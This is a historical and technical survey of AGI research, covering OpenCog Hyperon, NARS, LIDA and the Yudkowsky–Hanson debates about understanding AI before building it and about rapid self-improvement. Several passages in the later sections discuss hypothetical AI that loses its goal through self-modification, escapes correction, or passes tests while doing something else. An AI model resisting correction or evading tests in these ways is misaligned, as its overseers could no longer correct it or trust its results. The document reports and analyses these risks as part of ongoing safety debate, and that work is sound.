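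Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, proposed this as a general principle for any intelligence that has to run on realistic hardware. Each type of memory, such as memory for facts or for procedures, has its own kind of combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast to search. A mind needs a different method for each type of memory, and the methods have to help each other past these explosions. He defined being stuck mathematically and expressed synergy as an inequality between costs. In plain terms, a stuck process gains if

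cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it elsewhere + cost of translating the answer back < cost of carrying on alone

The mug example meets this condition because I chose facts about handles that happened to be in memory.

If the robot had known nothing about handles, PLN would have been stuck too. Goertzel offered the formal model as a step towards proving theorems about synergy and measuring it in real designs. A direct test would give the same tasks to each method alone and then to all of them together. Published experiments with combinations of OpenCog's methods used small, artificial problems, so they don't show whether synergy can contain combinatorial explosions in a system with a lot of knowledge.

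### What OpenCog did, and why its developers rebuilt it

By Goertzel's account, Novamente led to research papers and "some limited practical deployments", mostly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 his team also described virtual dogs in the online world Second Life that learned tricks by watching a person's character act them out. These programs worked, but each applied only part of the design to a narrow task.

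OpenCog's developers then ran into problems of scale and ease of use, and neural networks made these problems more pressing. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) reported that early links between OpenCog and neural networks depended on one network design and did not train the network together with the reasoning. That project rewrote PLN's formulas in PyTorch, a deep-learning library, so that the method used to train neural networks could also adjust PLN's probabilities. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog itself to the Torch library, but OpenCog was far slower than the neural software, especially on graphics processors.

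Around 2020 several developers decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch. The result, OpenCog Hyperon, keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should avoid inventing languages, because some had ended up spending thirty years on it. He made an exception because his team had already built prototypes in other languages and knew what it needed.

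MeTTa works mainly by matching patterns. Suppose the Atomspace contains the expressions (Sam is a frog), (Tom is a cat) and (Sophia is a robot). The query ($x is a robot) matches only the third, with Sophia in place of the variable $x. A program can use this match to produce a new expression, such as (I know Sophia the robot).

MeTTa programs are stored as expressions in the Atomspace so that one program can find, analyse and rewrite another. Lenat stored EURISKO's heuristics as frames for the same reason. Potapov rejected the easier option of writing Hyperon as a Python library because the system could not reason about Python code as part of its own knowledge. But MeTTa also allows "grounded" atoms, which can contain ordinary code or data from outside the language. If a programmer puts a neural network in one, the atom has a name and a place in the graph, but the network's calculations remain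 opaque. Hyperon's reasoning therefore becomes less explicit as grounded atoms do more of it.

In a 2023 paper, *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel and colleagues described Hyperon as a system in progress. In a later paper with the same title, Goertzel (2025) called it a practical path to beneficial AGI. The project's announcements are more enthusiastic. In a statement from the ASI Alliance, a partnership he heads, Goertzel said there were now "extremely fast and scalable" versions of the Atomspace and MeTTa, but that work remained to be done. In February 2026 he proposed HyperClaw, a layer that would coordinate language models, symbolic reasoners and other neural systems, according to the video summary *Hyperclaw*.

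A faster graph and a better language would help people experiment, but they are only tools for building a mind. Neither OpenCog nor Hyperon is known to have shown competence across a broad range of tasks in a published test.

### NARS: reasoning without enough knowledge or time

Wang's 1986 master's thesis was on reasoning with uncertainty, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1995 doctoral thesis at Indiana University on the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) defines intelligence as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Under this definition, an intelligent system has limited processing power, must respond in real time and can't choose which problems it will meet. AIXI makes the opposite assumption, that computation is unlimited.

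Each belief in NARS summarises the system's experience so far, and new evidence can always change it. NARS therefore treats nothing it has learned about the world as an axiom, the way a mathematical proof treats its starting assumptions.

The basic statement in NARS is that one thing is a kind of another, such as "crows are black things". Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives every such statement two numbers. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is all the evidence, then

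frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, normally 1. A system that has seen one crow, which was black, and a system that has seen 10,000 black crows both give the statement a frequency of 1, but the first gives it a confidence of 0.5 and the second 0.9999.

Wang wanted confidence to be zero without evidence, rise with every new piece and approach 1 without reaching it. His formula divides the amount of evidence the system has by the amount it will have after k more pieces. If the system has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and k is 1, its confidence is 10/11. One more crow can lower the frequency of black crows to 9/11 or raise it to 10/11, and confidence is one minus the gap between these values. Confidence is therefore higher when the next observation can change the frequency less.

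If a separate source reports four other crows, three of them black, NARS adds up the evidence. It now has 12 black crows out of 14, so the frequency is 6/7 and the confidence is 14/15. The order of the reports makes no difference. Before combining reports, NARS checks whether they share evidence, so that it does not count the same crow twice.

#### Do birds fly?

NARS can also generalise. In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 1993), the system learns that about 90% of doves fly and that doves are birds, and estimates that about 90% of birds fly. It then learns the same about swans, and finally that penguins are birds that don't fly. Wang used k = 2 at the time, but the calculation below uses his 2001 formulas, with k = 1.

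All the premises have a confidence of 0.9. In this type of inference, the weight of evidence for the conclusion is the frequency of "doves are birds" multiplied by the confidence of both premises:

w = 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

confidence = 0.81 / (0.81 + 1) ≈ 0.45

| Evidence so far | Weight of evidence | Frequency of "birds fly" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Doves and swans | 1.62 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
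| Doves, swans and penguins | 2.43 | 0.6 | 0.71 |

The penguins lower the frequency but raise the confidence, because the system now has more evidence. They don't refute the generalisation, though they would in a logic where "birds fly" means that every bird flies.

The example also shows a weakness in that doves, swans and penguins each count equally, even if there are a thousand times as many doves as penguins. PLN accounts for how common each kind of thing is, but somebody has to supply those figures or the system has to estimate them. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) finds that, when these figures are highly uncertain, multiplying PLN's probability by its confidence often gives a similar result to multiplying NARS's frequency by its confidence.

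Wang argued that ordinary probability hides the amount of evidence. A probability of 0.5 could describe a coin that someone has tossed a thousand times or one that nobody has tossed at all, and new evidence should change the second estimate much more. But statisticians don't have to store a single number. They can use a distribution over possible frequencies, which narrows as evidence accumulates. Wang's own formula for how strongly the system should expect a statement to hold next time,

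expectation = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k)

matches the average of a standard distribution of this type, and he acknowledges how close the two are. With k = 2 it is Laplace's rule of succession, which is more than two hundred years old. The disagreement that remains is about what the numbers mean. The statistician is estimating a true frequency, while Wang does not assume that there is one.

Evidence in NARS includes shared properties as well as shared examples. This offers one way to understand the Linda problem, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Probability theory rules this out, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But Linda shares more properties with the typical feminist bank teller than with the typical bank teller. *NARS as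 a Normative Model of Cognition* uses the system to reinterpret this and other well-known findings about human reasoning.

#### Deciding what to think about

In NARS, confidence falls with each step of a deduction. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) shows a current NARS program deriving "robins are animals" from "robins are birds" and "birds are animals". All three statements have a frequency of 1, but the premises each have a confidence of 0.9 and the conclusion has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. At this rate, a conclusion drawn from a chain of ten such premises would have a confidence of 0.35.

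NARS can't follow every chain of inference, so each task and belief has a priority. At each step the system selects a task and a related belief by priority, draws a conclusion and adjusts the priorities. It can answer quickly and revise the answer if given more time. An observer can read any belief and check any step, but can't easily predict the next step, because the priorities depend on everything the system has experienced. Wang's later views on AI safety relied partly on this dependence on experience.

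### What NARS programs have done

*Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (Version 4.1)* (Wang, 2000) presented a small Java demonstration that let users enter their own examples and watch the reasoning. In *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, Wang explained his plan to extend the logic in stages. The logic now has nine levels, from simple statements about kinds of things to time, action and self-monitoring.

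The clearest published comparison of NARS with another learning method is Hammer (2022), *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*. Hammer tested OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for real-time use, against Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. ONA instead collects evidence for statements such as "if the enemy is aligned and I shoot, I will hit it". Each program ran ten times on each task, for 10,000 steps per run.

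| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop command | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference was in Pong. A command to move left kept the bat moving until another command changed its motion, but the programs' input showed only whether the ball was to the left of the bat, to the right or level with it. Q-learning assumes that the latest observation and action are enough to predict what follows. They weren't enough in this game, and Q-learning never learned to use the stop command. ONA learned to use it in all but three runs.

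These results show that a program can learn simple skills by reasoning over explicit statements, about as well as a basic version of Q-learning does. They are modest, though, because a person had already turned the screen into labels such as "enemy left", so neither program had to interpret images. A label for the bat's direction might also have removed Q-learning's disadvantage. By 2022, DeepMind's neural networks had been learning Atari games from screen images for years.

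Other demonstrations are similarly small. In one of Brady's examples, the program twice receives the events "see food", "grab" and "have food", in that order. The next time it sees food and has the goal of having some, it grabs. It learned this rule from the two examples, without anyone writing it. Brady cautions that longer plans may fail, depending on how many steps of reasoning the program gets and which ideas it prioritizes. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) used NARS to judge the risk of a collision from the type, position, speed and direction of vehicles, with reasoning that people could trace.

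*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) presents 1,000 reasoning problems in English with translations into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. Each problem takes one to nine steps, and the answer is "true", "false" or "uncertain". Gabriel and Wang kept only problems that ONA answered correctly, so its perfect score on the set doesn't measure its accuracy. They want to train language models to translate ordinary English into statements that NARS can reason with.

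The translation can also change a problem's meaning. Their converter turns a rule of the form "if it is a pet, it is a cat or a dog" into two rules, "if it is a pet, it is a cat" and "if it is a pet, it is a dog." They acknowledge that the pair is stronger than the original. A reasoner can apply both rules correctly and still reach a conclusion that the English sentence doesn't support.

In January 2025 Wang wrote that current development focused on how NARS controls its reasoning and on its input and output. He listed practical applications as still under consideration. In July 2026 *Anti-Goal Reasoning* described a paradox in how NARS's logic handles goals and proposed an extension. After more than thirty years, NARS has a well-specified logic and several working programs, but the abilities shown in its published tests are far from those of the general-purpose thinking machine Wang set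 out to build.

### Voss's Adaptive AI and Franklin's LIDA

Peter Voss founded Adaptive A.I. in 2001. He wanted to begin with a general ability to learn from perception, like an animal's, and build language and abstract thought on top of it. The system would form concepts from incoming data continuously, without a separate training phase. Much as in Yudkowsky's plan, people would design how the system learned, and it would acquire most of its knowledge from experience. Voss did not think it needed sharp senses or skilful hands, and he gave Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as examples of people who were highly intelligent without them. His companies went on to sell automated telephone agents and a conversational assistant called Aigo. The products were useful for customer service, but he published too little technical detail for outsiders to tell how much they relied on his AGI design.

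Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, based his systems on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. According to Baars, many unconscious processes work at once and compete for attention, and the mind broadcasts the winner's information to all of them. Franklin's group first built IDA, a program for the US Navy that negotiated with sailors by email about their next posting, searching the available jobs and checking the Navy's rules. Its successor, LIDA, adds learning. It repeats a cycle in which it interprets the situation, selects the most important part, broadcasts it, and uses it to learn and to choose an action. In a household robot, for example, the sight of somebody drinking from a cup might win the competition and reach the action-selection process before the robot reached for the cup. IDA could do a real clerical job, but its designers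 had supplied the knowledge it needed. LIDA has served mainly as a model of the human mind, and Goertzel noted that it was unclear whether Franklin or Baars thought the theory applied to other kinds of intelligence.

### The book and the conferences

These researchers shared a goal but agreed on little else. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, collected their designs, with chapters on Novamente, AIXI, Voss's plan and Yudkowsky's five levels. It also included Wang's "The Logic of Intelligence", which appears in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* as well. Another contributor, Łukasz Kaiser, wrote about searching for programs, and ten years later he co-invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

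Some of the group had already met at a workshop in the Washington area in May 2006, where Wang presented his plan for NARS. Franklin's university hosted the first AGI conference in March 2008. The conference has taken place every year since. The eighteenth was in Reykjavik in August 2025, and its proceedings include Goertzel's new Hyperon paper.

The conferences gave researchers with unfashionable designs a place to publish and other specialists to argue with, but they did not produce a common test. Hammer chose Pong, Franklin's group chose assigning sailors to jobs, and Goertzel's team chose teaching virtual dogs, so the published results don't show which design came closest to general intelligence.

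## The argument that intelligence must be understood before it is built, 2006–2008

Each designer at the first AGI conference expected a different arrangement of parts to become intelligent, and none could show in advance that theirs would. Yudkowsky had been in the same position in 2002. Between 2006 and 2008 he argued that people should understand intelligence before they try to build it. One of his reasons concerned what would work, and the other concerned what would be safe.

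### From a blueprint to a theory

In 2000, Yudkowsky announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived. In June 2006, he told Hibbard that he could no longer defend his early proposals about an AI's goals, and that it was far easier to say what was wrong than what was right. They were arguing about his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in a book on global catastrophes in 2008. In an August 2006 draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI was that people decide too early that they understand it. The chapter does not list levels or modules for an AI's mind.

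*Artificial Addition*, an essay from November 2007, shows the change. It retells his story about a world where nobody knows how addition works. In 2002 the story's moral had been that a mind needs several levels of organisation. In 2007 he mentioned that only in passing and emphasised that the researchers don't know what numbers are, and that none of them suspects this is the problem. Instead of trying to find out, they propose other solutions. One wants experts to enter more sums, while another wants a machine that learns sums by looking at sets of apples. Others look to evolution, brain scans, or a computer as powerful as the brain, which they predict will arrive on 27 April 2031 between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning.

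The five-level design had a similar gap, because Yudkowsky had not found a way to represent concepts that met his own requirements. By his later standard, he should have solved that problem before designing the rest.

His example of a real insight was Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how events influence each other, with probabilities attached. Suppose your burglar alarm rings and you conclude that there was probably a burglar. Then you hear about a small earthquake nearby and change your mind. In standard logic, anything that follows from a set of premises still follows when you add another premise, so researchers had invented dozens of special logics to let a program withdraw a conclusion. Probability theory needs no special rule for this. Say the chance of a burglary on any night is 1%, the chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, the two are independent, and the alarm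 rings whenever at least one of them happens and at no other time. Then

P(alarm) = 1 − (0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.011

P(burglary | alarm) = 0.01 / 0.01099 ≈ 0.91

P(burglary | alarm and earthquake) = 0.01

The earthquake is enough to explain the alarm, so the probability of a burglary falls back to 1%. Yudkowsky thought that researchers without this insight would have kept patching their logics forever, and that building general intelligence required insights of the same kind.

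He thought programmers had to understand how their AI learned and what it was aiming for, but not everything it would know, and they did not have to predict its actions. An AI built before Copernicus, he wrote in the chapter, could have discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun even if its programmers believed the opposite, as long as they understood inference. A programmer who could predict every move of a chess program would have to play at least as well as the program, but a weaker player can still know that it is searching for a win.

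Yudkowsky therefore proposed a course of study rather than a design for an AI. In the chapter's closing pages, he wrote that the relevant knowledge was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology and several other subjects, and that researchers would need to train for years before they could make progress. He wanted multi-year grants for young scientists who had become interested in the problem on their own. He feared that a sudden hundred million dollars in funding would mostly go to people who had rewritten their grant proposals to qualify. He thought building an AI ultimately had to be "the exact application of an exact art".

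### Why resembling the brain is not enough

Yudkowsky's argument about what would work was aimed mainly at people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because brains are made of neurons. It has four steps:

1. Only a tiny fraction of possible designs are intelligent, just as only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms make a working car.
2. Someone who chooses a design without knowing why it should work will therefore almost certainly miss.
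3. Sharing one feature with the brain doesn't supply that knowledge, because the brain has countless other features and nobody can say which ones make it intelligent.
4. So the resemblance gives no reason to expect a neural network to be intelligent.

He compared people who ignored this to alchemists. An alchemist wants gold but cannot say how much lead will make how much gold, or why the recipe should turn lead into gold rather than gold into lead.

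In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, from June 2008, Yudkowsky challenged neural network builders to explain, without mentioning the brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. That December he asked researchers who used logic to explain how their deductions would add up to intelligence. He thought the network researchers had never put this question to their rivals because they could not answer it themselves. Instead, they had presented neural networks as a revolt against logic and treated every failure of logical AI as evidence for their own approach. But those failures did not show that a better AI would do without logic, just as a computer's failure when unplugged does not show that a better computer would have no processor.

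He did admire one biologically inspired machine, a robot that learned to run in about a minute using around twenty artificial neurons. Its builders had based the neurons on detailed study of biology and given each its own name and equation, so they knew how the network worked. What most people called neural networks had much less in common with real neurons.

Yudkowsky preferred to describe those networks as a piece of mathematics. The perceptron, from 1957, answered yes if the weighted total of its inputs was positive. It could not learn a rule as simple as "one input or the other, but not both". Take two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b. To say no when both are 0, b must not be positive. To say yes when only one is 1, it needs

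w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0

Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is also above zero, so the perceptron outputs yes when both inputs are 1, but the rule requires no.

A network with another layer of units between input and output can represent the rule if those units do more than add and multiply. The problem was how to train it. Backpropagation solved this by working backwards from the output to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error. In hindsight this looked so simple to Yudkowsky that he would have guessed it took researchers between five minutes and three days to find, but by his count it took them seventeen years. He concluded that people who put off work on Friendly AI because AI was thirty years away were foolish, since the mathematics might take that long.

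He even thought a neural network was easier to analyse than a typical logic program, because the network did its work on the computer, where he could look at it, while the logic program depended on a person to type in that Socrates was human. He also wrote that networks' failure to produce general intelligence over thirty years proved nothing by itself. His wording was so scornful that people later disagreed about whether he had predicted that networks would fail or had only attacked a bad reason for expecting them to succeed.

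#### How much computing power can replace understanding?

In December 2008, Yudkowsky conceded that copying a human brain part by part or repeating evolution on a computer would eventually produce an AI, even if its builders didn't understand it. Repeating evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a simulation of a quintillion planets.

The 2006 draft has a more general version of this argument. Yudkowsky suggested asking how much understanding AI required, instead of the usual question of how much hardware it required. He expected better hardware to reduce the understanding needed. Natural selection was the extreme case, since it produced intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding.

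This is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim in *Artificial Addition* that an idea won't work until you know it will. If computing power can replace understanding, the argument depends on how much computing power is needed to do so, and Yudkowsky gave no estimate for neural networks. The example of evolution doesn't provide one, because backpropagation searches far more efficiently. Evolution has to try a random mutation to find out whether it helps, whereas backpropagation calculates a useful direction for every weight at once, even when there are millions, with a few times the computation needed to run the network. Such a method might need much less computing power than evolution and very little knowledge of how minds work.

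### What readers objected

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was criticizing outdated AI research. One wrote in 2008 that the research community had outgrown most of what he described, that Cyc had always been minor in funding and staff, and that serious researchers had moved on from talk of brains to the mathematics of statistical learning. The reader suggested he look at current work by people such as Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, who were then at Stanford.

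Yudkowsky largely agreed. He liked statistical learning because its researchers could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumed and exploited. He criticized people who were openly trying to build general intelligence, many of whom still trusted methods they couldn't explain. His argument therefore hardly addressed the possibility that mainstream machine learning, which he admired, could lead to AI.

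Yudkowsky discussed one such case. Someone at a conference told him that Google's translation program was a triumph for mysterious AI, because it translated Arabic though nobody on the team spoke it. Yudkowsky answered that the team understood the learning algorithm, so they no more needed to know Arabic than the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue needed to play chess well. Peter Norvig of Google then told him that the team had started with a proper Bayesian calculation and taken a couple of steps away from it. Theory gave the team a starting point, but they built a working translator without a full account of why the final version succeeded.

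One reader said in 2008 that AI might need some insight and a great deal of parameter tuning that nobody could explain. When readers discussed the December 2008 essay again some years later, another objected that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces programs that nobody understands but that beat the alternatives.

Hardware and data were a further problem for the argument. A reader who agreed with Yudkowsky pointed to file sharing on the internet, where one person with the right algorithm seemed to have achieved what should have taken hundreds of thousands of people. Another replied that systems for passing files between computers had existed since the 1970s. Napster, the music-sharing service, became famous because it arrived when home connections were fast enough to make it useful. If AI was similar, researchers might already have had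 a workable algorithm and been waiting for computers that could run it at a large enough scale.

The brain was hard to explain with the learning theory of the time, which held that a system with too many adjustable parts tends to memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. One reader asked how the brain, with its vast number of synapses, could generalise at all. If the theory couldn't explain the one general intelligence known to exist, a designer who followed it closely might have rejected a design that would have worked.

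Another commenter worried about Yudkowsky's method of reasoning from the details of how an AI would have to work, saying that it usually gives worse forecasts than looking at how similar cases turned out. The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky might be an exception but did not want others to imitate him.

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky compared building AI without understanding to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. One reader pointed out that a blind shot is more likely to hit than no shot. A second reader replied that this was William Tell's target, with a person standing under the apple, so a near miss could be worse than not shooting. A third noted that Tell must have practised on safer targets first. This exchange is about safety, for which Yudkowsky had a different argument.

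### Keeping a goal through self-modification

In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky argued that neither neural networks nor evolved programs were suitable for an AI that rewrites itself. His reasoning does not assume that these methods are weak:

1. A sufficiently capable AI can rewrite its own code, and people may be unable to correct it once it is more intelligent than they are.
2. It must therefore keep the right goal through every rewrite.
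3. To be justified in expecting this, its designers have to understand how the system chooses its actions and how it checks changes to itself.
4. Neural networks are opaque. The user doesn't know how a network reaches its decisions, and there is no easy way to find out.
5. Evolutionary programming, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best, produces code that usually does what the tests ask for. The code may also do something else that the tests don't detect.
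6. So an AI built by either method might lose its goal, or never have had the intended one, without anybody knowing.

The second step sets a very high standard. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a mistake. After 1,000 rewrites, the chance that the goal has survived is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and after 10,000 it is below 0.01%. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, each one can have a failure rate of only about 1 in 100,000.

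Testing can't easily establish such a rate, so Yudkowsky looked to chip design. Engineers could not patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so they proved parts of its design correct. A person chose the intermediate steps, one program constructed the formal proof, and a simpler program checked it. Such a proof is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might check changes to its own code this way.

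The engineers could do this only because they had chosen a design they understood. A theorem in computer science rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program does multiplication, let alone something more complicated. But engineers can build a calculator without such a method, just as they can build a bridge that carries 30 tons without predicting the strength of every possible heap of steel.

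Chip designers can also write down exactly what multiplication is, but no one had a comparable definition of Friendliness. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does, from philosophical failure, in which the code works as intended but the programmers intended the wrong thing. Even a perfect proof protects only against technical failure.

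His description of networks as opaque is consistent with his remark that they were easier to analyse than logic programs, because the remark concerns the training procedure and the description concerns the trained network. Backpropagation is simple enough that anyone who knows calculus can say what it does to the weights, but this doesn't reveal what rule the finished weights follow. Google's translation team could manage without knowing Arabic because users would notice a bad translation and the team could fix it, but an AI with the wrong goal may not let anyone correct it.

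Yudkowsky also worried about timing. Researchers had improved neural networks and evolutionary methods over decades without considering Friendliness, and he did not believe that anyone could invent a Friendliness module at the last moment and add it to a finished design. He compared the problem to the Y2K bug, which forced programmers to repair old software that stored years as two digits. In the case he feared most, mature, powerful, public techniques would combine to make an unfriendly AI, and making a Friendly one would require redoing thirty years of research.

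### The network and the tanks

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with the story he had used against Hibbard. In his version, US Army researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 100 of forest without tanks. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it correctly classified all 100 remaining photographs. In the Pentagon's own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

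The researchers in the story took care to hold back half the photographs for testing, which ruled out the possibility that the network had simply memorised the answers. The chance of guessing all 100 correctly was about 1 in 10³⁰. But the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs, and a test can't distinguish two rules that give the same answer on every example in it.

Hibbard regarded the tank network as a failure of intelligence, which a better system would avoid. Yudkowsky replied that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if trained on the same examples. He asked Hibbard to imagine researchers who wanted a weather detector, trained a network on the same photographs and were dismayed when it detected tanks.

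The tank story probably never happened. Yudkowsky himself wrote in a footnote that he could not find a first-hand report. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a search that lasted more than five years and found only people repeating each other. The versions differ in almost every detail. The network is supposed to distinguish tanks from trees, American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. It instead detects clouds, shadows, the time of day, blurred photographs or how the film was developed. The tanks appear on cloudy days in some versions and on sunny days in others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a "legend" in 1992, but Hubert left that word out when he told it in a book the same year.

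The story may have grown out of a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their earlier study had already considered a processing step that removes differences in overall brightness, so they were aware of the danger. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later said that, about half a century before, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a tank-detecting network and had suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If the story began there, people retelling it gradually turned his suggestion into an experimental result.

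Similarly, in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network to tell wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to see whether people would notice when given an explanation of the network's decisions. Within a year, someone was describing the network's reliance on snow as an accident.

The legend is therefore not evidence of how often trained networks fail in this way. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* accepts that biased training data is a real problem but argues that the story exaggerates it. Yudkowsky's point about examples still holds because many rules can fit the same data. More varied photographs would have removed the ambiguity about the weather, but not every ambiguity about situations that nobody could photograph yet, such as a galaxy full of molecular smileys.

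### A warning that assumes AI can be built blindly

In a reply printed with part of the chapter in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), the philosopher Colin Allen argued that Yudkowsky's advice, like telling investors to buy low and sell high, was true but gave no practical guidance. Allen pointed out that engineers modify inherited designs and test them repeatedly, and asked where someone who wanted to build a Friendly AI should begin. He also thought the dangers might differ depending on whether AI came from explicit reasoning or from processes like those in neural networks, so a useful assessment had to look at the methods engineers were using.

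Allen was right that the chapter contained no method. Yudkowsky had discarded his own design and had only the outline of a replacement. But the warning about opaque systems did not depend on having an alternative, because someone can show that a design is unsafe without knowing how to build a better one.

It also didn't depend on his doubts about neural networks. If nobody could build a powerful AI without understanding it, nobody would need to worry about the goals of an AI that its builders didn't understand. Yudkowsky had taken that danger seriously for years. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that wiping out humanity would be easier than building a Friendly AI. People could do it by combining a few things that worked, without necessarily knowing why, into a system that improved itself. The 2006 draft describes AI arising from a similar accumulation of working algorithms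 and adds that better hardware makes this easier without making the result any friendlier.

One of his readers expected AI to come from a researcher with 10,000 failed programs on a hard drive who finally had the right idea. The reader thought the researcher should then stop to think about Friendliness before trying it. "But after so many failures how could you resist...", the comment ended.

An opponent of the safety argument would have to attack one of its own premises. AI might improve slowly enough for people to keep correcting it, so no single rewrite would have to be perfect. Researchers might also find ways to discover what a trained network has learned, since Yudkowsky said only that this was not easy. And readable parts would not automatically make a system safer. Lenat could read EURISKO's heuristics but did not see at first why H59 had such a high score.

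## Objections from Hanson, Goertzel and Wang, 2008–2012

Yudkowsky argued for understanding an AI before building it, on the assumption that it might soon become too powerful to correct. Robin Hanson questioned this assumption in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. He agreed that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow very quickly, but he doubted that one project would pull far ahead of all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, which Yudkowsky expected to take weeks or hours and to happen in one place.

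### One insight or thousands

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building such tools with computers. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson didn't think a few more insights would have made much difference, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

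Yudkowsky thought an AI, unlike Engelbart's team, could improve the machinery it thought with. He compared this to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year gives its owner $30 over three years if the owner spends the money, but the yearly payments grow if the owner uses them to buy more bonds.

Yudkowsky had written that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that its creator, Lenat, had gone on to waste his life on Cyc. On 1 December 2008 Hanson answered that anyone who admired EURISKO this much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. In 1993 Lenat and R. V. Guha wrote that content was the bottleneck and that Cyc's software was only a means of adding more. If they were right, a project with a cleverer architecture but little knowledge would start far behind.

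Yudkowsky answered with the renaming test he had used against semantic networks. The chess computer Deep Blue would pass it, because it would play exactly as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check simple sets of axioms, but he called the rest of its contents "fake knowledge". Hanson replied that people would fail the same test, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word they heard or spoke became a new random symbol. A person in this position would indeed be unable to converse, but could still recognise a cup, pick it up and drink from it, whereas Cyc had no abilities of this kind.

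Yudkowsky also compared Cyc with a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated. A trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson saw no reason to limit AI research to things that chimpanzees can do. He wrote that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from.

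*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective, judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right about Cyc. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might not have enough content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. This left his broader view intact, since even if knowledge matters more than architecture, Cyc could fail because hand-written assertions are a poor way to store knowledge.

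### How architecture and content combine

Yudkowsky did not deny that a mind needs content, but he argued that its architecture determines how fast it can acquire that content. Other species had been accumulating adaptations for millions of years longer than people, and people overtook them because a human brain can learn things that theirs cannot.

Some invented numbers show how much this argument needs. Suppose the existing AI projects double their knowledge every year. A newcomer with a better architecture doubles its knowledge every six months but starts with a hundredth as much. It catches up after t years, when

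4ᵗ = 100 × 2ᵗ

which gives t ≈ 6.6. To catch up in four weeks, the newcomer would have to double its knowledge about 87 times a year. A better architecture therefore wins eventually in this example, as Yudkowsky said, but it wins in weeks only if it is enormously better. If rivals copy the architecture in the meantime, it may never win at all.

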